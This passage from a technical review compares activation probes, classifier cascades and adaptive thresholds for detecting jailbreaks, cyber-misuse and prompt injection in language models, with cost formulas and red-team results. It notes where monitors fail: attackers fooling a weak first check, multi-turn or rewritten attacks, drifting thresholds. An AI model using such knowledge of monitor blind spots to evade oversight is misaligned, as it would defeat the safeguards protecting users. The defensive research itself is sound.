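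The saving shrinks if the small classifier is often unsure. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) put a classifier with 147 million parameters in front of a guard model with 8 billion. On a safety benchmark, the small classifier escalated 43% of prompts when it had to be 95% confident to decide alone, and 62% when it had to be 99% confident. If compute is roughly proportional to parameter count, the formula gives savings of only about 2.2-fold and 1.6-fold. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer difficult cases than a safety benchmark, so the escalated share might be lower.

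### How a linear activation probe works

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear activation probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p_t = σ(w · h_t + b).

Here h_t contains the activations at token t, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sum inside the brackets is the probe's logit.

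The protected model has already computed h_t, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per activation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on all layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations, or about 377,000 per token. A separate classifier needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so even a fairly small one with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many as the probe.

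Unlike RLT, the image detector described earlier, a linear probe needs no recovery networks or repeated runs of the model. But the probe has to learn from labelled harmful examples, while RLT needs only benign ones, so a probe's developers must worry more about attacks unlike those in the training data.

The earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe could match a standalone classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. Using a probe as the first check and the largest available classifier as the second reduced computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. The red-teamers (people who try to break a system to test it) had attacked other models protected by other detectors, so the study didn't measure how the probe would perform against someone targeting it. The researchers warned that attackers might find it easier to fool the weak first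 check, in which case the strong one would never run.

### Scoring a response as it is written

Constitutional Classifiers++, published in January 2026, is the best-documented cascade of this kind. It guards Claude against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its probe must produce a score at every token so that the system can stop a harmful response partway through. An erroneous spike at a single token could therefore block a harmless answer.

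Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over the last 16 tokens during training:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16.

In use, they replace this with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit with the previous average. This has much the same effect, but the system has to store only one number between tokens.

The training labels cause another difficulty, because each label covers a whole exchange. Imagine two exchanges with the same harmless opening, only one of which later becomes harmful. Standard training would push the probe towards a high score on that opening in one case and a low score in the other, so it would settle on 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each token the weight

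w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ),

with τ set to 1, and train the probe to minimize

Σ_t w_t × ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t)),

where y is the label of the exchange and ℓ is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is largest for confident errors. Tokens with low scores have almost no weight, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless at little cost. If it gives a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange, that token gets a large weight and a large penalty. This matches how the system works in use, where a single flag is enough to stop a response.

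To test the probe alone, the researchers used about 7,000 red-team exchanges from people whose exchanges were never used for training. They set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe on all layers, and probes on fewer layers did worse. Averaging the logits and weighting the loss each helped, and using both worked best. The probe almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but flagged more benign scientific requests.

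The production system escalates an exchange when the probe's score passes a threshold. A second classifier, also fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, then examines the prompt and the response together. The final score combines both logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Keeping the probe in the final score improved detection. On red-team exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The errors of the probe and the external classifier were therefore more independent, which a cascade needs, and averaging their scores removed more of these errors.

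### Results in production and under attack

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring live traffic without acting on the results. Only about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a flag, so the probe alone would have been far too inaccurate to use for refusals.

The cost formula reproduces the main savings. Set the cost of the second classifier to 1. In Anthropic's earlier two-stage system, the first check was a language model that cost about a third as much, and it escalated about 10% of traffic:

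C = 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433.

The first check accounts for 0.333 of this, which is the 77% share given earlier. In the production system the first check is a probe that costs practically nothing, and it escalates 5.5%:

C = 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055.

Dividing 0.433 by 0.055 gives 7.9, which matches the roughly eightfold reduction in compute that Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of the reduction comes from replacing the first model with a probe, which would have cut compute 4.3-fold even if the escalated share had stayed at 10%.

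The formula fits the earlier two-stage system less well. That system used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier before it, but a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient classifier. The cascade itself therefore accounts for a factor of 1.8, while the formula predicts 2.3. The published inputs are rounded, and the formula omits any compute used to route traffic between the stages.

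The table compares the four systems. Computation figures are relative to Anthropic's reimplementation of the original Constitutional Classifiers, which used one classifier for prompts and another for responses.

| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
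| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers found the vulnerabilities in a programme that paid them up to $35,000 for detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Nobody in the programme got either cascade to answer all eight questions, but experts outside it got the earlier cascade to do so, with considerable effort and automated tools.

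One discovery is too few to show that the final system is the most robust. If it were as vulnerable as the earlier cascade, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 discoveries on average, and there would be a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even if it were as vulnerable as the oldest system in the table, that chance would be 12%. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through. The results are good evidence that the cascade cut computation about fortyfold without an obvious loss of robustness, but much weaker evidence that it made the system more robust.

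Most of the reported drop in refusals must have come from something other than the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published for the original system, but their own reimplementation of the original had a rate of only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more often than the earlier cascade.

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation of Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers on an earlier model. This estimate depends on the share of inputs escalated to the second check staying near 5.5%. Because the probe uses almost no computation, the added computation grows in direct proportion to that share, which a benign shift in the inputs could raise.

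### Probes on much longer inputs

A probe scores each token, and these scores have to be combined into one decision about the whole input. The best way to combine them depends heavily on the input's length. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The long test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code, with a harmful request added to some.

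The table shows how different ways of combining token scores performed on the long prompts. An attention probe learns which tokens should count most in its average.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
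| MultiMax probe, highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging over the whole prompt fails because it dilutes the signal. A harmful request of 900 tokens contributes only a thousandth of a plain average over 900,000. Taking the highest score avoids the dilution, but then any one of nearly a million tokens can cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens,

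v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j, for j from t − 9 to t,

where v_j is the score of token j and α_j is its learned weight. The score for the prompt is the highest v̄_t. A single odd token has less influence on this than on a simple maximum, while a short harmful passage still stands out.

Training directly on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for so many long prompts don't fit in the training hardware's memory. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite and test programs, also tried about 2,500 probe designs, and its best did about as well as the one the researchers chose by hand.

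Shifts other than length also caused trouble. The chosen probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. When another model had rewritten the attacks to make them harder to recognize, the probe missed 42% and Gemini missed 21%. These gaps are a good reason to keep a second check, provided the probe escalates the difficult cases.

### Choosing which inputs to escalate

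Anthropic's probe escalates every input that scores above a single threshold, while Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Their system accepts inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini. This saves money on obvious attacks, but the probe has to be reliable at the top of its range because Gemini doesn't check the inputs flagged there.

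With about 8% of inputs sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The error measure weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Sending Flash more inputs than the best setting made the results worse, because Flash's wrong answers then replaced correct ones from the probe.

Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the cost formula, escalating 8% of inputs cuts the cost only about 12-fold, and a 50-fold cut would require escalating about 2%. The 8% and 50-fold figures can both be correct if they come from different threshold settings, or if the escalated inputs were much shorter than average. The error bars of most settings overlap, so it is uncertain exactly which setting is best.

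The findings informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The study covered only inputs, so it didn't test whether a probe could stop a harmful response partway through. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried another rule. They ranked all inputs by the probe's score, sent those closest to the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two scores. For the same amount of computation, this did better than the probe or the language model alone. It helped even when the language model was less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes.

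That rule suits their test data, half of which was high-stakes, because the boundary between the two classes then falls roughly in the middle of the ranking. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the middle is full of ordinary benign inputs, and the rule would send those to the second check. An operator would have to escalate inputs near the top of the ranking instead, as Anthropic does.

### How accurate the first check is by itself

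McKenzie and colleagues' probes detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Many of these conversations aren't attacks. The researchers trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o, using activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on six other datasets. They compared six ways of combining the tokens: the average, the maximum, the last token, the highest average over a window, and two kinds of weighted average.

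The plain and weighted averages did best. Google DeepMind found the opposite for long prompts, but the tasks differ. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole exchange, while a cyberattack request can take up only a few lines of a huge prompt.

The best probe's AUROC averaged more than 95% on the development data, with about a millionth of the compute of a language model monitor. But at an FPR of 1%, it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using a probe as a first filter with an FPR of 20% to 40%, where it catches far more. By the cost formula, those rates would limit the saving to between 2.5-fold and fivefold, much less than Anthropic gets from escalating 5.5%.

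GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers removed the cases it found ambiguous, so real traffic would be harder to classify. They tested only about 100 deliberately difficult examples, such as serious requests phrased as jokes, and did not test attackers who optimize against the probe.

A newer study suggests that a probe need not be less accurate than a language model. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. Beam works as an agent, so a session can include hundreds of thousands of tokens of requests, reasoning and tool use. At each token, the probe compresses 5,120 activations from one layer into 64 numbers and uses them to update a memory of 128 numbers, so its score can depend on earlier parts of the session. The probe has about 350,000 parameters.

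Alfano and colleagues divided each session into passages, such as single requests or actions, and had a language model label them. The training set contained just over a million of these passages. They set every detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of benign sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large general-purpose language model prompted to act as a monitor, caught 72.7%.

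The difference is smaller than it appears, because at those thresholds the probe also flagged 10.8% of benign passages, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. At the level of whole sessions, the probe detected 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%. The probe's lead was clearer at the stricter 1% setting, where it detected 80.2% of harmful sessions and the best language model detected 73.3%. However, the probe was trained on labels from the same process that produced the test labels, while the language models were not. On short, isolated requests from another benchmark, the language models did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

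In a controlled comparison, probes trained on passage labels were much better at locating the harmful part of a session, but probes trained on one label per session were slightly better at telling harmful sessions from benign ones. The simpler session labels may therefore be enough for a first check that escalates entire sessions.

The probe needs about 688,000 operations per token. Beam uses about 23 billion parameters per token, or roughly 46 billion operations, so the probe adds less than 0.002% to the arithmetic. The measured slowdown was much larger. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of Beam's four graphics processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a fifth processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but output per processor then fell by about 20%.

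An automated red-teaming system succeeded against Beam in 1,282 of 15,507 recorded attempts (8.27%). Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks to see which ones the probe would flag. Only 0.56% of all attempts both succeeded and went unflagged, but they included at least one attack for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The attacking system had never received feedback from the probe, so the replay shows how well the probe catches attacks designed to beat Beam alone. It does not show how many would get through if the attacker could also adjust to the probe.

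## The case for thresholds that follow recent traffic

A benign shift in the inputs can make a threshold unreliable even though the score still separates adversarial inputs from benign ones. This happened to the image detector RLT when images were pixelated. Yun and colleagues fixed it by setting a new threshold, but they could do this only because they knew about the change and had pixelated benign images. Researchers who monitor sensors, servers and networks automate the adjustment by recomputing the threshold from the most recent scores.

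The detector computes those scores anyway, so an update adds only a little arithmetic. It also needs no labels, which usually arrive late, if at all. When attacks are rare, recent traffic is almost entirely benign. In the service described earlier, with 100 attacks among a million inputs a day, only about one of the last 10,000 scores would come from an attack, so those scores form a nearly clean calibration set that stays current.

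A frozen threshold can fail badly when legitimate behaviour drifts. In *Feature-Context Consistency*, Bayram and Cordy (2026) looked for malicious accounts among Ethereum wallets and Reddit users. One standard anomaly detector had a threshold set for an FPR of 5%, but its FPR rose to between 89% and 100% as the legitimate accounts drifted. Bayram and Cordy switched to a new score that compares each account with its neighbours and hardly drifts, so its threshold could stay frozen. Operators who want to keep their existing score can use a moving threshold instead.

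### A running mean and deviation

The simplest rule flags any score more than k standard deviations above the average. *FourStat* (2026), a paper on anomalies in time series, traces the fixed version to a 1930 work by Shewhart. The moving version updates the mean m and the variance v with every new score s:

m_t = (1 − λ) × m_(t−1) + λ × s_t

v_t = (1 − λ) × v_(t−1) + λ × (s_t − m_(t−1))²

threshold = m_t + k × √v_t

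The rule has to store only m and v. The constant λ determines how fast old scores lose their influence.

RLT's score, for example, is the sum of the squares of two standard normal values. If these values are independent, benign scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the chance that one exceeds s is e^(−s/2). With k = 3, the threshold starts at 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. If λ is 0.01 and the next score is 6, the running mean rises to 2.04, the variance from 4 to 4.12, and the threshold to 8.13. If all benign scores suddenly rose, the running mean would cover 63% of the increase after 100 inputs and 95% after 300.

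A larger λ makes the threshold follow changes faster but also react more to chance. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) warns that random fluctuations in the scores can move a threshold and so reduce detection.

Some thresholds that researchers call adaptive do not follow traffic. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at the mean benign score plus 2.5 standard deviations, or at 1.2 times the highest benign score if that is larger. They compute both values once, from clean validation data, and the threshold differs between layers of the network but not over time.

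By contrast, *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) recomputes the mean and standard deviation of the records' scores at every step to find poisoned records in a language model agent's memory. Low scores are suspicious, so the threshold is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. A record's suspicion level grows while its score is below the threshold and decays otherwise. The rule needs a fairly large memory. No score in a group of n can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the group's mean, so with ten records and a multiple of 3, no score could fall below the threshold.

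### A rolling quantile

A rolling quantile applies the conformal rule for a fixed threshold to a moving window. The detector keeps the last n scores in sorted order and uses the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉ as the threshold, where a is the target rate. Each new score replaces the oldest one.

With a window of 19 scores and a target of 10%, the rank is 18, counting from the lowest, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If the three highest scores are 9, 7.5 and 6, the threshold is 7.5. A new score of 8 exceeds it, so the detector flags the input. The 8 then replaces an old score of 1.2 in the window, and the threshold rises to 8.

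A window of n scores requires storing n numbers, and finding a new score's place among 1,000 sorted ones takes about ten comparisons. The window's size therefore affects how quickly the threshold reacts more than it affects memory or computation. A target FPR of 0.05% needs at least 1,999 scores, which a service with a million inputs a day collects in about three minutes. Keeping the true FPR reasonably close to that target would take 19,999 scores, or about half an hour of traffic. A small service with 1,000 inputs a day would need 20 days to collect that many, and its traffic might change several times before the window refilled.

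### A mixture of two groups

The third rule assumes that recent scores come from two groups, benign and adversarial, and that each group follows a normal distribution. A standard algorithm starts with a guess at the two groups and estimates how likely each score is to belong to each. It then recomputes each group's mean, deviation and share of the total from those estimates, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. The threshold is the score at which the two groups are equally likely:

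w_b × f_b(s) = w_a × f_a(s),

where w is a group's share and f its density. If both groups have the same deviation σ, this gives

threshold = (m_a + m_b)/2 + σ²/(m_a − m_b) × ln(w_b/w_a).

Suppose benign scores average 0.1 and adversarial scores average 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If half the inputs are attacks, the threshold is 0.3, with an FPR of 2.3% and a TPR of 97.7%. If 1% are attacks, the threshold rises to 0.415, and the FPR falls to 0.08% and the TPR to 80%. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the threshold is 0.53, which is above the average adversarial score, and the detector misses 62% of attacks.

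The fitted mixture has only five numbers, but the algorithm needs the whole batch of scores to find them. It also needs enough attacks to form a visible group. With 100 attacks in a million inputs, the algorithm would probably fit the second group to some unusual kind of benign input instead.

### Extreme-value fitting of the tail

A very low FPR depends on the few highest benign scores, and a window may contain almost none of them. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, fill the gap with a theorem from the statistics of floods and storms. For most distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high level t approximately follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution:

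P(X − t > x, given X > t) ≈ (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ).

Here σ is the scale of the tail and γ its shape. Positive values of γ mean a heavy tail, and negative ones mean that scores have an upper limit. Inverting the formula gives the threshold that a value should exceed with probability q:

z = t + (σ/γ) × [(qn/N)^(−γ) − 1],

where n is the number of values so far and N is the number above t (the peaks). When γ is zero, this becomes z = t + σ × ln(N/(qn)).

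Siffer and colleagues' algorithm, SPOT, starts with about 1,000 values, sets t at the 98th percentile and fits γ and σ to the 20 or so peaks. After that, it does one of three things with each new value:

- If the value exceeds z, SPOT flags it and leaves it out of all later calculations.
- If it lies between t and z, SPOT adds it to the peaks, refits the curve and recomputes z.
- If it lies below t, SPOT only increases n by one.

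On the RLT scale, the 98th percentile of benign scores is 7.82, and the tail has σ = 2 and γ = 0. For q = 0.001, the threshold is 7.82 + 2 × ln 20 = 13.8, which is exactly right. A plain quantile would have to use the highest of the 1,000 scores. At q = 0.0005, it would have no finite threshold, while the formula gives 15.2, which is also correct.

*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that a fitted tail can in principle reach false-alarm rates below 1/n, where n is the number of scores, but it tests its threshold only at 1% and 0.1%. The extrapolation is also sensitive to γ. If the fit in the example had produced γ = 0.2, the threshold would have been 16.0 and the true FPR a third of the target. With 20 peaks, the standard error of γ is about 1/√20, or 0.22, so an error of that size is ordinary. The fit improves with more peaks, but it never has the finite-sample guarantee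 of the conformal rule.

SPOT assumes that the distribution of values stays the same. Its drift version, DSPOT, subtracts the average of the last d unflagged values from each new value and runs SPOT on the difference. If benign scores slowly rise by 3, so do the average and the threshold. DSPOT handles a change in level but not a change in spread. In a test on satellite measurements of a magnetic field, the upper threshold stayed too high after the pattern of peaks changed, because DSPOT keeps every peak. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent ones.

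On a 2017 laptop, SPOT took an average of 0.35 milliseconds per value and stored 1.9% of the values, while DSPOT took 0.39 milliseconds and stored 2.0%. Almost all that time must go into refitting, which happens for only about one value in 50, so each refit takes nearly 20 milliseconds. An operator can avoid the delay by refitting at fixed intervals instead. If a detector receives a million inputs a day, it also accumulates about 20,000 stored peaks daily unless the operator caps them.

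SPOT's main security test used network traffic from two days in August 2012. SPOT monitored the share of packets in each 50-millisecond window that were requests to open a connection, which rises when an attacker scans a network. It caught 86% of the attack traffic with an FPR under 4%. The target q was 0.01%, but it applied to windows, while Siffer and colleagues counted errors in individual connections and flagged every connection in a suspicious window. A detector can therefore meet its target for the units it scores, such as windows, and still have a much higher false-alarm rate for the units the operator cares about, such as connections.

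*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) adds two safeguards to the method. It uses a plain quantile when there are fewer than 30 peaks, and it lets the threshold change by at most 5% per window. Peaks are the top 2% of scores, so getting 30 of them requires about 1,500 calibration scores. The 5% limit prevents one unusual window from moving the threshold far, but it also means the threshold needs at least 15 windows to double.

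### What each rule holds constant

Updating the running mean keeps the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations (k) from the mean, but it doesn't fix the false positive rate (FPR). With k = 3, the FPR is 0.13% if benign scores are normally distributed, 1.8% if they follow the RLT example, and as high as 10% for an arbitrary distribution. A benign shift that changes the shape of the distribution therefore changes the FPR even when the mean and deviation are up to date.

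A rolling quantile keeps the flag rate constant, and therefore the workload. At a target flag rate of 1%, a service with a million inputs a day gets about 10,000 flags, however many of the inputs are attacks. When there are few attacks, nearly all of these flags are false positives. If 50,000 of the inputs are attacks, there are still only 10,000 flags, so even a perfect score catches at most a fifth of the attacks. The flag rate approximates the false positive rate well only while attacks make up a much smaller share of traffic than the target flag rate.

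A constant flag rate can be an advantage for a cascade because it also fixes the amount of compute required. A rolling quantile would keep the share of inputs that Anthropic's probe escalates near 5.5% through any benign shift in traffic. During a surge of attacks, however, it would leave some suspicious inputs unexamined.

The mixture rule lets the number of flags rise and fall with the estimated number of attacks. It aims to minimize total errors, so it treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. SPOT comes closest to holding the FPR constant because it tries to model only normal values. A fifth option is to hold constant the share of flags that are false. In simulations in *Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications* (2025), a fixed threshold exceeded the limit on that share when anomalies were rare. A dynamic threshold stayed within the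 limit by becoming stricter, so it detected fewer anomalies.

An adaptive threshold can catch more anomalies than a fixed one simply because it flags more inputs. Li and Gautam (2025), in *Segmented Confidence Sequences and Multi-Scale Adaptive Confidence Segments for Anomaly Detection*, argue that static thresholds soon become obsolete, and tested adaptive ones on sensor records from chip manufacturing. A fixed threshold at the 99th percentile caught 6 of 143 defects with 12 false alarms. An adaptive method that splits the records into segments and sets limits for each caught 30 defects with 104 false alarms. Its false positive rate was 6.4%, compared with 0.7% for the fixed threshold, and a looser fixed threshold would also have caught more defects. The adaptive method had a "confidence level" of 99%, but its limits lay only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, which would give a false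 positive rate of about 7% for normally distributed scores.

Whether flagged scores count in the update also affects what a rule holds constant. If they count, attacks enter the calibration data, so attackers can raise the threshold. If a rolling quantile excludes them, each new window lacks the top 1% of benign scores, so the next threshold is lower and flags slightly more benign inputs. After the window has refilled ten times, the detector flags about 10% of benign inputs instead of 1%. SPOT has a milder form of this bias because at q = 0.001 it discards about one benign peak in 20.

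Leaving flagged scores out of updates can also freeze the threshold. If a sudden benign shift lifted every score above the threshold, DSPOT would flag every input from then on, because it does not update its average after a flag. A rolling quantile that counts flagged scores recovers within one window. Labels showing which flags were false would remove the dilemma.

### Weighting past scores by age or similarity

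A rolling window counts recent scores fully and older ones not at all. Weighted conformal methods replace this cut-off with a weight between 0 and 1 for every past score. The p-value of a new score becomes

p = (1 + total weight of past scores at least as high) / (1 + total weight of all past scores),

and the detector flags the input if p is below the target. If every weight is 1, this is the standard conformal rule.

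Suppose benign scores have recently risen, and 10 of the last 999 are higher than the new input's score. Without weights, p is 11/1,000, or 1.1%, and a detector with a target of 5% flags the input. Now suppose each score has 0.99 times the weight of the next newer one, so the weights add up to about 100. If the ten higher scores are recent and have an average weight of 0.9, p is (1 + 9)/101, or 9.9%, and the input passes.

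The drawback of the fading weights is that the history counts for only 100 scores, however long it is, so p cannot fall below 1/101. A target of 0.05% requires a total weight of at least 1,999, which means multiplying by 0.9995 instead of 0.99 at each step and reacting about 20 times more slowly.

Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, apply an existing theorem on how far the FPR can then exceed its target a:

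FPR ≤ a + Σ w_i × d_i / (1 + Σ w_i).

Here d_i measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if the new score and past score i swapped places. If the scores are exchangeable, every d_i is zero and the bound reduces to the ordinary guarantee. The bound is useful when the heavily weighted scores are those most like the new one, but nobody can observe d_i directly.

Martinez Gil and colleagues therefore learn the weights from the stream. Their anomaly score is the error of a pretrained forecasting model. On normal data, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that 1% of them lie below 1%, 5% below 5%, and so on. After every ten scores, the method compares recent p-values with that pattern and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. If the signal repeats, the method can learn to give more weight to errors from the same part of the cycle. It runs separately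 for each of 15 forecast distances and takes the median p-value.

Martinez Gil and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets with labelled anomalies, none of them attacks on a model. With the forecaster Chronos, the method's average false positive rate was 7.7%, compared with 11.1% for unweighted conformal scores and 12.3% for a threshold based on a normal distribution. Its average calibration error was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.8 and 7.5 for the other two. These figures favour weighting, but the differences are smaller than the variation between datasets. The researchers also used the labels to pick the best threshold for each method, so the false positive rates are not what an operator would get by choosing a target in advance.

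Learning the weights this way assumes that past scores are mostly normal. If some share of them came from anomalies, the p-values can be too high by up to that share. The method also adapts to anomalies that persist. Martinez Gil and colleagues count this as a benefit because an engineer needs only one alarm when a machine enters a new state. For adversarial inputs it is a drawback, because the detector needs to flag later attacks in a campaign as reliably as the first.

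The other approach gives more weight to calibration inputs that resemble current traffic, whatever their age. According to Hennhöfer and colleagues, this assumes that what counts as normal for a given kind of input stays the same even if the mix of inputs changes, and that every kind of input in current traffic also occurs in the calibration set. If a photo service starts to receive more night-time pictures, giving more weight to the night-time pictures in the calibration set can correct the threshold. But if the service receives pixelated images and the set contains none, weighting cannot correct for them. If the set contains only a few, they receive very large weights and the threshold becomes unstable. The exact guarantee also holds only if the weights are correct, and they are usually estimates.

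*Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), a defence for electricity demand forecasts, applies a related idea without learning from live traffic. For each new window of a customer's data, it finds the most similar window in a fixed pool of that customer's trusted history and uses that match to set its thresholds. Attacks cannot enter the pool once it is fixed, but a new pattern of use may have no match in it, in which case the system does not try to repair the input.

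### A malware defence that adjusts to each batch

Two studies apply moving or self-setting thresholds directly to adversarial inputs. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) describes a system that protects a classifier that detects malicious Windows programs. The system runs the classifier ten times with random parts switched off and uses the variance of the outputs as its anomaly score. If the score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier examines features that are harder to manipulate, as in a cascade. The system also rounds the program's features more coarsely as the score rises.

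The threshold τ changes in small steps:

τ_(t+1) = τ_t + η × (slope of J at τ_t), where J = robustness − λ × overhead.

For example, with η = 0.01 and a slope of 2, τ rises by 0.02. The update is meant to balance protection and computation, with λ setting their relative weight. It does not hold the FPR or the flag rate constant.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Computation | Accuracy without attacks |
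|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.3% | 1.00× | 91.4% |
| Static thresholds | 38.8% | 1.85× | 90.6% |
| Adaptive thresholds | 34.4% | 1.76× | 91.0% |

The adaptive version did better than the static one on all three measures. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi describe the static version as more robust but needing more computation, yet in their own results more attacks succeeded against it. The gap of 4.4 percentage points is probably real, since it is larger than the 1.6-point spread between runs of the adaptive system. The adaptive version used only about 5% less computation.

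It is unclear how the adaptation produced this gain. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi write that the threshold rises under attack so that more programs get the second examination. But their algorithm gives a program that examination when its score is above the threshold, so raising the threshold would send fewer programs to it. They also define robustness as the share of attacked programs that the system classifies correctly, which nobody can measure in live traffic without labels. The timings leave out feature extraction, although the threshold determines which programs need extra features. The study is modest evidence that an adjustable threshold can outperform a static one, but it is not evidence that the adjustment can work from unlabelled traffic alone.

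### Embedding drift and a cap on false positives

Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, use the mixture rule to detect prompt injection in emails. Their detector, ZEDD, turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embedding of a clean version of the same text. The score is

drift = 1 − cosine similarity,

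which is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. "Drift" here means the distance between two texts, not a change in traffic over time.

ZEDD fits two normal distributions to the scores and starts from the score at which they are equally likely. It then searches for a threshold that meets preset targets of an FPR of at most 3% and a flag rate of about 50%. The test set had 51,603 pairs of texts, half of them with an injection. Sekar and colleagues tried four encoders, the models that produce the embeddings. They report the FPR for each, which can also be calculated from the reported accuracy and TPR because half the pairs were attacks.

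| Encoder | TPR | Reported FPR | FPR implied by accuracy | Reported FPR with a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 81.78% | 1.7% | 0.28% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.75% | 5.5% | 4.11% | 5.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.45% | 2.3% | 3.35% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 94.52% | 2.2% | 3.60% | 5.4% |

One encoder exceeded ZEDD's 3% cap on false positives by the reported figures, and three did by the implied figures. ZEDD applies the cap to its fitted normal curve rather than to the benign texts themselves, so if real benign scores have a heavier tail, more of them will exceed the threshold than the curve predicts. A conformal threshold computed from a separate set of benign pairs would not depend on the curve's shape.

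Loosening the cap to 10% barely improved detection. With Sentence-BERT, the false positive rate rose from 1.7% to 8.1%, while the share of jailbreaks caught stayed at 86.2%. The attacks that ZEDD missed must have scored well within the range of benign inputs, where no reasonable threshold could separate the two.

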